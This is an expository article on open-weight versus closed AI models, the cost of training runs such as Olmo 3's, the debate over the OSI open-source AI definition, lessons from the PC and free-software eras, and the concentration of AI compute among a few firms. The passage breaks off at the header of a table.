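# Open and proprietary control of large neural networks, and the concentration of computing power and data

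## What it takes to build, run and check a large neural network

A large neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but a training process sets the weights, using trillions of words of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on trained networks of this kind, called models. Building one takes data, specialist staff and a great deal of computing power, or compute. A few firms own most of the compute and hold data that others cannot get. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about how far publishing weights reduces the power of the firms that control the compute and data.

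### One model from start to finish

Few developers describe their work in enough detail for an outsider to follow it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, did so for Olmo 3, a family of language models from late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sets out the data and code, and gives the running times and cost for the larger version, which has 32 billion weights.

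Ai2 began by collecting web pages, academic papers and computer code. It removed duplicates, favoured the better documents and ended with a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the mix at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Ai2's staff and their university partners, close to seventy of whom signed Ai2's paper, did the sorting and engineering, but other people had written the raw material.

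In pretraining, the longest stage, software feeds this text to the network. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software computes a loss, a measure of how poor the predictions were:

L(w) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

Here w stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens and xₜ for the token that actually appears at position t. The loss is small when the network gives the actual text a high probability. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the larger Olmo 3, it repeated this step more than 600,000 times, with about eight million tokens each time.

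Developers measure the computation for such a run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. Ai2 used 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens in this run, which by this rule took about 10²⁴ FLOP. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to do that many.

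Ai2 used Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres. It ran 512 of them for nine and a half days, then 1,024 for another 35. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), an account of the energy that went into Olmo 3, the cloud company Cirrascale housed the chips in Texas and Austin Energy supplied the power. The largest developers use far more chips, which they own or rent from hyperscalers, the biggest data-centre owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

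A pretrained network continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. After two short stages of training on selected and longer documents, Ai2 fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. It first used example questions with worked answers, then pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the software adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Morrison and colleagues report that writing them took so long that the chips for adjusting the weights were idle about three quarters of the time. Ai2 also needed a second supplier of compute at this point, using almost five million hours of AMD chip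 time on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate synthetic training examples.

The 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days from start to finish and cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. That sum excludes the experiments needed to find a training recipe. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, excluding the work on Frontier, and 82 per cent of those hours went into experiments, failed runs and comparisons of settings. At the same price, the total comes to nearly $17 million. The pattern seems to hold at much larger scale, since they cite an estimate that final training runs made up only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing costs at three major AI companies. The published cost of a final run is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend, unless the newcomer also gets the recipe and can skip most of the experiments.

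Apertus, an open 70-billion-weight model from a Swiss public consortium, took about six million GPU-hours to train on 4,096 chips, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, requires chips for as long as anyone uses the model, and whoever operates the service pays for them. At two bytes per weight, Olmo 3's 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and even at half a byte each it would need 18 H100s just to store them.

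### Four powers

Control over a model consists of the powers to train, run, modify and inspect it. One firm may hold all four, or different people may hold each.

Training, or making a new model from data, requires everything described above, including money for failed attempts. Running an existing model requires only its weights and enough chips to hold them.

The computing power needed to modify a model is closer to that needed to run it than to train it. The final fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight chat version of Olmo 3 took 7,128 GPU-hours, under one per cent of the time used to train the underlying model. To find good settings for stages of this kind, Ai2 ran experiments that used more than ten times the compute of the final runs. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made one of its smaller models by training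 Alibaba's Qwen on answers from R1, DeepSeek's own larger model.

Outsiders can inspect a network to different degrees. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and the activity inside the network. Neither includes the training data, and its absence has caused problems for researchers. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from research on reinforcement learning, where most work starts from models whose training data is secret. If the test questions were already in that data, meaningless rewards can raise a model's score as much as correct ones. A researcher who cannot search the data has no easy way to tell whether the training method worked or the model had already been trained on the questions.

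OpenAI and Anthropic hold all four powers over their leading models. Ai2 gave away as much as a developer can with Olmo 3. Anyone may run, modify and inspect the model, and repeat its training from the published recipe, but repeating the training still requires access to a thousand H100s.

### The range of release

A developer can keep a model for internal use or choose how much of it to share. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and offers access through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, but usually not the training data or the full training code. With a fully open model, the developer publishes the weights, data and code.

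| Release | Run | Modify | Inspect | Train again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Developer only | Developer only | Developer and invited outsiders | Developer only |
| API (closed model) | On the developer's or a partner's servers, on its terms | Only with tools the developer offers | Inputs and outputs | Developer only |
| Open weights | On any hardware large enough | Yes, within the licence | Weights and internal activity | No, for lack of data and code |
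| Fully open | On any hardware large enough | Yes, within the licence | Weights, activity, data and code | Yes, for those with the chips |

Real releases fall between these rows. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, come with much of their training data but not all of it, according to *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard by Lambert (2026), who helped build Olmo. Licences also vary in what they allow. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 once they pass a $20 million threshold, and the terms for Google's early Gemma models allowed Google to restrict use remotely. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

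### What counts as open source

In software, "open source" has a settled meaning: anyone may read, change and share the program's source code. AI companies apply the label to systems whose licences carry restrictions that open source does not allow, according to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* from the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Critics call this misuse openwashing. The OSI, the non-profit that maintains the software definition, published the AI definition in October 2024, partly to stop the practice.

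The Open Source Initiative defines an open-source AI system as one that people may use, study, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. They must also receive the system in the form a developer would want for modifying it. For machine learning, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

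The dispute is about that last part, because data information is different from the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sort training data into four classes. A developer must share data that the law allows it to share, and must say where others can get public web material and data on sale. It must describe data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records, in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients. OSI argues that a stricter rule would shut open-source AI out of medicine and confine it to a tiny niche, since laws that permit training on a text often forbid sharing it. It also holds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the training data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, backed the definition for similar practical reasons.

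Opponents answer that the data is the source code. FOSS Force reported that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, would apply it to AI unchanged for that reason. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, a post on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier also equates the data with source code and accuses OSI of giving in to companies that want both secrecy and the label. At FOSDEM, a yearly free-software conference in Brussels, the Free Software Foundation argued in February 2025 that training data should be free, so that users can retrain a model from scratch. The most careful criticism may be Kühn's (2024) *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, which objects that the definition does not ensure that the public can reproduce a system. Kühn did not know whether freely licensed data was the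 only acceptable answer, and wanted OSI to issue recommendations until someone did. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) reported that Perens and another critic, Amanda Brock, were still unpersuaded.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the ability to modify a model with the ability to repeat its training or inspect its data. OSI is right that people can modify a model without its training data, as they do when they fine-tune a downloaded one. But the critics correctly point out that nobody can repeat the training or search the data with only a description of data they cannot obtain.

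The best-known open models do not meet even OSI's milder standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, September edition) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some other models do supply one. When OSI's volunteers tested the definition, they passed an early OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia but failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Mozilla's report also praises a Swiss national model whose makers released weights, data and code. But people mostly use the prominent models, and about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Whatever others build on these models inherits choices that a few developers made and did not explain.

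### The position in December 2026

Closed American models lead, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, and Google came next with 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight group with 46, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The order at the top varies by measure. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, 22nd in the November rankings of Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at a given time.

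People outside the companies that trained these models can therefore run versions that are only months behind the best, and can modify them within the terms of a licence. The companies mostly keep the training data and methods to themselves, and few of the people who download the models own the chips they would need to use that data or those methods. This raises the question of whether giving more people one of the four powers also gives them the others.

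## How personal computers and free software spread control of computing

Between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s, individuals and small firms gained forms of control over computing that large organisations had held. Cheap, compatible hardware let them own computers, and free software let them read, change and share the programs they ran. The two changes had separate causes, and after each, a few companies regained a good deal of control.

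### Sharing a mainframe

In the 1960s a computer was usually a mainframe, which filled a room and needed its own air conditioning and trained staff. IBM's System/360 was the leading range. Its processor and memory cost from $225,000 for a Model 40 to $1.9 million for a Model 75, according to the University of North Dakota's *A Brief History of Computers (Cont.)*. Disk drives, printers and other devices typically brought the total to between 1.8 and 3.5 times that price.

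Organisations that could not afford a computer rented time on one. History of Computer Communications gives an estimate for 1966 of about 800 service bureaus, which together sold $650 million of computer time and services a year. At a traditional bureau, customers handed over their data on punched cards and waited for a report.

Time-sharing let people use rented computers interactively. Someone at a terminal types slowly and thinks between commands, so a processor that serves one person is idle nearly all the time. A time-sharing system used this idle time by saving the state of one user's program, switching to the next user's, and returning so quickly that each person seemed to have the whole machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) unveiled such a system in 1961. Two years later it began Project MAC, whose planners wanted to supply computing to anyone, anywhere, like telephone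 service or electricity. The Computer History Museum's *The Virtues of Sharing* also describes the system at Dartmouth College, which came with BASIC, a programming language for beginners.

Many more people could now use a computer, but the mainframe's owner still decided who had an account, what it cost and which programs were available, much as the operator of an API does today.

### The microprocessor and the Altair

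A microprocessor is a computer's central processor on a single chip. Intel developed its first, the 4004 of 1971, for the exclusive use of the calculator maker Busicom. Three years later, Intel put the 8080 on general sale. Intel's *50 Years Ago* explains that any company could buy one for $360 and program it for its own purposes.

MITS, a small firm in New Mexico, bought 8080s in bulk for $75 each and built them into a computer kit called the Altair 8800. According to *The Altair 8800 Computer* (Edwards, 2018), the kit cost $397, and MITS had sold 2,500 by May 1975 and 5,000 by August. With 256 bytes of memory, the basic machine could do very little, but its owner could run any program that fitted, at any hour, without an account on someone else's computer.

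Cheap chips also removed the reason for time-sharing, which was to avoid leaving an expensive processor idle. According to IBM's *Time-sharing*, processors cost so little by the early 1980s that one person could have one all the time and leave it idle.

Owners still depended on the manufacturer. Apple, Atari, Commodore and Tandy sold machines that could not run one another's programs, so anyone who changed brands had to buy or write their software again.

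### The IBM PC and its copies

In 1980 IBM had about 40 per cent of the world computer market but no product in the fast-growing market for very small machines. *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) describes an internal study which found that the parts alone, bought through IBM's normal channels, would cost more than the planned retail price. IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, therefore let a group in Florida ignore company practice. The group bought its processor from Intel, its disk drives from Tandon and its power supplies from Zenith. It published the technical specifications so that other firms would write software and make accessories. Microsoft supplied the operating system, the program that manages the machine and starts other programs. Microsoft had bought the system from a local company for $50,000, and because IBM did not ask for exclusive rights, Microsoft could sell it to others as MS-DOS.

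IBM launched the PC in August 1981 at $1,565, according to The Henry Ford museum, and sold about a million in three years. Competitors could buy nearly all of its parts, but not the BIOS, a small program on a chip. The BIOS started the computer and contained routines for reading disks, detecting keystrokes and displaying text. MS-DOS and many applications called these routines constantly, so a rival machine needed a BIOS that responded the same way.

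Copying the chip was illegal. *Send in the Clones*, a history of the early compatible machines, describes how another computer maker, Franklin, duplicated the built-in software of the Apple II and argued that copyright did not cover code that only a machine could read. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in August 1983. But copyright covers a program's code and not its function, so manufacturers could lawfully reproduce the function by the clean room method. One person writes a specification of what the program does, and another, who has never seen the original, writes new code to match it.

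Compaq, a Texas start-up, hired fifteen programmers for the job and kept out anyone who knew IBM's BIOS. They went through the thirty biggest applications on the market one at a time, identified every call each made to the BIOS, and found by trial and error what response it needed. In 1983, its first year of sales, Compaq sold 53,000 portable computers for $111 million. (The Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones* has a higher figure, over $150 million.)

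In the spring of 1984 Phoenix Technologies and Award Software each offered to license a lawful compatible BIOS to any manufacturer, so companies no longer had to develop their own. A newcomer could now order standard components, add MS-DOS and a ready-made BIOS, and sell the result. By 1986 compatible machines were outselling IBM's own by a wide margin. IBM tried and failed to move the market to a new proprietary design, the PS/2.

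The low price of personal computers let people own one and decide what it ran. Standard parts let owners repair or extend their machines with components from any supplier, and let small companies become manufacturers. Compatibility made owners less dependent on any one manufacturer, because a dissatisfied customer could buy the next machine elsewhere and keep the same programs.

### From shared code to sold code

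PC owners could run any program they bought, but they could seldom change it. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into binary code for the machine. Software companies normally sold only the binary.

Manufacturers of early mainframes gave software away to help sell hardware. According to *What is open source?*, IBM supplied source code with its machines and accepted customers' corrections. From 1955, its customers also traded their own programs through a group called SHARE. Companies that wanted to sell software could hardly compete with free software. One of them, ADR, sued IBM, and rivals' complaints led to a Justice Department antitrust suit. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*, IBM "unbundled" many of its programs in 1969 and sold them separately from the hardware. This opened the market to independent software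 firms, which had good reason to keep their source code secret because they made their money selling programs.

Hobbyists went on sharing software, including the version of BASIC that Bill Gates and Paul Allen had written for the Altair. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, Gates (1976) complained that fewer than one in ten Altair owners had paid for it and that the royalties came to less than $2 for each hour of work. "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?" he asked, arguing that copying would keep people from writing good software.

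### GNU and copyleft

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, believed that anyone who liked a program had a duty to share it. In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) refused to sign software licences that forbade sharing and proposed to write GNU, a complete replacement for the Unix operating system from AT&T's Bell Labs. Universities had adopted Unix when AT&T charged them nothing, but AT&T later made them pay for updates.

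Copying the design of Unix let Stallman split the work on GNU among scattered part-time volunteers. He expected that on most projects their work would not fit together, but Unix consisted largely of small utilities whose behaviour was already specified. A volunteer could rewrite one utility alone, and if it worked with the rest of Unix, it would probably work with the rest of GNU. Stallman also asked manufacturers to donate computers that could run in a residential area without sophisticated cooling or power.

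The principles came a little later. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a free program as one whose users have four freedoms:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0);
- to study how it works and change it (freedom 1);
- to redistribute copies (freedom 2);
- to distribute their modified versions (freedom 3).

The freedoms are numbered from zero because the project had three around 1990 and later added the most basic one, which it had left out. "Free" refers to liberty, so anyone may charge for a copy. Freedoms 1 and 3 require the source code, which the project defines as the preferred form of the program for making changes. The Open Source Initiative later applied the same test to AI systems.

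An author could grant all four freedoms by giving up copyright and putting the program in the public domain. A company could then improve it and sell the new version without source code, and the company's customers would have none of the freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* sets out a remedy that uses copyright law against this:

1. The author keeps the copyright. Without the author's permission, nobody else may distribute copies or altered versions.
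2. The author adds a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute the program, provided that they pass it on under the same terms.
3. People who change the program may keep their version to themselves. If they distribute it, they must give the recipients the source code and the same freedoms.
4. A distributor who withholds these has no permission to distribute at all, and is infringing the author's copyright.

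Stallman put these terms into the GNU General Public License (GPL) in 1989. A programmer might want to contribute an improvement that the employer would rather sell as a closed product. The GNU Project says that the employer usually released the improvement after learning that it could lawfully distribute it only as free software, and that the project's C++ compiler exists only because of copyleft. Other free licences, including the MIT licence that DeepSeek uses, impose no such condition, so companies may build closed products from the code.

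### Linux and work over the internet

By 1991 GNU had most of its parts but no finished kernel, the central program that divides the processor and memory among the others. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote one for PCs with Intel's 80386 chip, which makers of compatible machines had helped make common. He posted the source code on the internet. People who tried it sent back patches, short files listing the lines they had changed, and Torvalds merged the ones that seemed good and published a new version. He adopted the GPL in 1992. Together, the Linux kernel and the GNU programs formed a complete free operating system.

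It is debatable how much of this was due to ideals. *Free and Open Source Software*, a sceptical account in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, attributes Linux and the similar BSD systems to a market failure, because around 1991 nobody sold a solid, reasonably priced Unix for 32-bit PCs. If someone had, it argues, hardly anyone would run Linux today. Nobody can test that claim, but a gap in the market would explain why several free systems appeared at about the same time, some of them without copyleft, though not how so many strangers managed to work on them together.

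The publisher Tim O'Reilly, writing in 2026, attributes that to design more than licensing. In the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft packed features into their web servers, the programs that send pages to browsers. The free Apache server stayed small and had a simple way to attach extensions, so outsiders could add what they needed without asking permission or waiting for the next release. It became by far the most popular web server. OpenOffice also had an open licence, but it was one large block of code and never attracted much of a community. Unix had drawn many collaborators even under AT&T's proprietary licence. O'Reilly chose these examples to support a thesis, but they are consistent with what Stallman expected in 1983.

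According to *Will the AI revolution be democratized?* (Davis, 2026), Linux now runs most of the world's web servers and is the basis of Android, which is on four billion phones. Davis credits mostly volunteer labour, but that describes the early years better than the present, since *What is open source?* attributes over 80 per cent of contributions to companies. Gates had asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing. Much of the work on Linux is done by paid staff at firms that depend on the system.

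### What free software is worth

National accounts mostly miss free software because nobody pays for a copy. In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024) estimated the cost of replacing it. They calculated that rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If the packages did not exist and each company using one had to produce its own substitute, the total would be $8.8 trillion, according to The Stack. It also reported that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

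The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because it counts the same package again for every company that uses it, which shows how much of the value comes from copying. It is probably too high as a measure of what companies save, because if a popular package vanished, some firm would write a replacement and sell it to thousands of customers for much less than each would spend writing its own. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

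About five per cent of the developers accounted for 96 per cent of the $8.8 trillion, according to Heise's *Harvard study*, a news report on the paper.

### Who gained control afterwards

Compatibility weakened IBM, but every compatible PC needed an operating system that ran the same programs, and nearly every manufacturer got it from Microsoft. The programs also needed a processor that could run Intel's instructions. IBM no longer led development of the machine it had designed. When Intel released the 80386, IBM chose to wait, and Compaq used the new processor first.

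Developers wrote for Microsoft's Windows, the successor to MS-DOS, because most customers had it, and customers chose Windows because it had the most programs. The judge in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft called this the applications barrier to entry. He found that a newcomer could not attract many customers even if Microsoft charged well above a competitive price for a long time (findings reproduced in the Department of Justice's *The Applications Barrier to Entry*, 2006). People could buy a PC from dozens of makers but had little choice of operating system. According to the judgment of 2000, printed in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*, Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs was above 95 per cent.

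Free software offered an alternative to proprietary programs, but the GNU General Public License (GPL) requires sharing source code only when someone distributes a program. A company that modifies Linux and runs it on its own servers does not have to publish its changes, because its customers receive only web pages or results. Facebook and the large cloud companies built closed services on free software in this way. The GNU Project wrote a stricter licence, the Affero GPL, which requires anyone who lets the public use a modified program over a network to publish the changes, but Linux and most other widely used packages do not use it.

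Even the full source code would not have let users replace such a service. *What is open source?* was written by a co-founder of Elgg, a free program for running social networks. The value of MySpace lay in the people already on it, so Elgg could not give users their own MySpace, although the press said it could. The cloud also brought back the 1960s arrangement in which customers rent time on machines that someone else owns. Davis observes that although free software is everywhere, seven technology companies now make up a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, up from 12.5 per cent in 2016.

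Hardware can also prevent people from using the freedoms a free licence grants. Some devices contain free software but run only the manufacturer's version, which in the GNU Project's view makes the freedom to change the program a pretence. Permission to inspect code does not ensure that anyone does it. At one time two thirds of the web relied on OpenSSL, an encryption package with one full-time developer and $2,000 a year in donations. More recently, an attacker spent years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program in most versions of Linux, and then inserted a backdoor that gave access to machines running it. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor by accident.

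### The conditions for the spread

Five conditions made the spread of control possible, and neural networks meet some of them better than others.

1. People could afford the machines, and the same machines served for using software and for making it. Stallman asked for computers that would work in a house, and Torvalds wrote a kernel on a home PC.
2. Copying was almost free. Once someone had written a program, a million people could have it for little more than the cost of one. This never applied to the hardware, which became cheap because factories competed to make it.
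3. Users could get the source code and edit it. They had the same text that the developers worked on, so a competent programmer could find a fault, correct it and compile the program again at home.
4. The work came apart into pieces. Fixed interfaces let volunteers who had never met write a utility or an extension each, and test it without rebuilding the rest.
5. A licence kept the shared code open. Contributors needed permission to change and pass on one another's work, and copyleft stopped distributors from taking that permission away from the next user. The evidence that copyleft itself was necessary is weaker, since Apache and the BSD systems spread without it.

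## Why a few firms hold most of the computing power for AI

Training a rival to Claude or ChatGPT takes millions of hours of computing on data-centre chips, so nobody can build one the way Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, on the kind of PC that would run it. The cost of that computing is part of the reason a few firms hold most of the computing power for AI. The other reasons are how the largest firms pay for their chips and how few companies make them.

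### The cost of one training run

The rule of six FLOP per weight per token gives the approximate compute for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of weights that take part in processing each token, and D the number of training tokens. Prediction takes two of the six, a multiplication and an addition. Correction takes the other four, because the software must work out how the error depends on each weight and also on the signals that pass between the network's layers. Many recent models send each token through only some of their weights, and N then counts only these active weights, or active parameters.

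Take a model with 100 billion active weights and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or other chips. At a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 3 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 8.3 million H100-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish in five weeks. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $17 million.

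### What the final run leaves out

Many companies could raise $17 million for a final training run. Ai2 used about as many chip-hours on the whole Olmo 3 family as such a run would take, but most of them went into experiments and failed runs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper on the economics of the AI market, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that cost estimates usually leave out such runs. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs make up 10 to 23 per cent of research computing costs. At that share, a developer with a $17 million final run would spend between $70 million and $170 million on research computing.

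Salaries add to these costs. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers like to work where the chips are, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading labs. If a lab employed 200 researchers at $1 million a year each, an invented but not extravagant figure, a year of their salaries would cost twelve times as much as the final run. Access to chips has also drawn researchers out of universities, which have far less compute. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

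Firms also need computing power for inference, which means running trained models for users. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for that year at $16 billion, so serving its users probably cost several billion dollars.

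Frontier developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and a finding that spending on frontier runs had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a run in late 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. OpenAI's budget allows a rough check. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to research, and final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of that half, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion to $6 billion on all its final runs that year. Both figures are estimates based on proportions from earlier years, but they suggest that a leading developer now spends billions of dollars on final runs and tens of billions on compute overall.

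### Why size pays

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. If training and research cost F, each unit of output costs v to produce, and the developer sells q units, the average cost of a unit is

A(q) = F/q + v

Suppose the fixed cost F is $1 billion and the variable cost v is $1 per million tokens. A firm that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million. A firm that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $2 per million, so it can make a profit at prices where the smaller firm would lose money. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the same fixed cost over many markets.

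Sales then help to pay for the next model. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the company's share sale prospectus. Success also attracts investors. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which analyzes the same prospectus.

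Even a firm with money may have to wait for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Developers therefore reserve capacity long before they need it. Forlini lists Anthropic's commitments as $417 billion in contracts that begin in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that begins between 2028 and 2031. Chip leases may bring the total to $750 billion or more.

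Such contracts keep capacity from competitors, but they are also risky. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses its models, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, its customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8 billion of future business. A supplier would not accept a promise of hundreds of billions of dollars from a small company whose future income was this uncertain.

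### From the chip factory to the rented hour

Anyone building an AI data centre depends on a chain of companies, several of which have few or no rivals. A new PC maker in 1986, by contrast, could order standard parts from competing suppliers.

- **Tools.** The most advanced chips have features so small that manufacturers print them on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines.
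- **Manufacture.** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that goes beside them.
- **Design.** Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that it had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Programmers have also written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it costly to switch, much as the stock of Windows programs protected Microsoft.
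- **Assembly and housing.** Other companies build the chips into servers, and data-centre owners find land, cooling and electricity. A site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone.
- **Rental.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds. Oracle and specialist firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda also rent out AI chips by the hour or under long contracts.

At most of these stages, a new entrant must spend heavily before its first sale, just as a new model developer must. The biggest buyers have reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips (Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium), but this makes financial sense only for a company that will use enormous numbers of them. These buyers still need TSMC to make the chips. High profits and government subsidies encourage new factories, and Korinek and Vipra mention subsidies of more than $50 billion from the United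 States and €43 billion from the European Union. Governments also restrict who may buy the chips.

Hyperscalers also pay Nvidia lower prices than smaller customers do, and Epoch AI adjusts its estimates for this. Nvidia's five biggest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta had about a tenth.

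No register of chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many each supplier sold from the supplier's revenue and likely prices, then divides them among buyers. For Nvidia, it combines the company's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates of what each bought, and compares the result with the buyers' capital spending. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. Because many inputs are uncertain, it repeats the calculation with values drawn from plausible ranges and reports the median and the middle 90 per cent of the results.

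The 71 per cent is therefore an informed estimate, not a count. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, and the data omit chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI also attributes to a technology company some chips that the company owns jointly with outside investors. Errors that affect both dates equally should matter less for the rise from 63 per cent, although the evidence on Oracle's purchases before 2025 is thin.

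Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports a higher figure from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who warned that three companies control two thirds of AI compute. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which the four hyperscalers other than Meta, which has a tenth, together have only about 61 per cent.

The biggest owners of computing power are still buying more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the full year, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. These sums include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5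 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, which suggests that even the largest buyers cannot get everything they want on time.

Few others could finance this spending. Until recently, most of the money came from the profits of established businesses such as advertising, software and retail (Fortune, 2026). Even so, by May 2026 the spending was consuming most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

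### Who uses them

Owning a chip and using it are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic hold almost none of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI labs get only a part. In September 2026 Epoch AI published these estimates of the compute that five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

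| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
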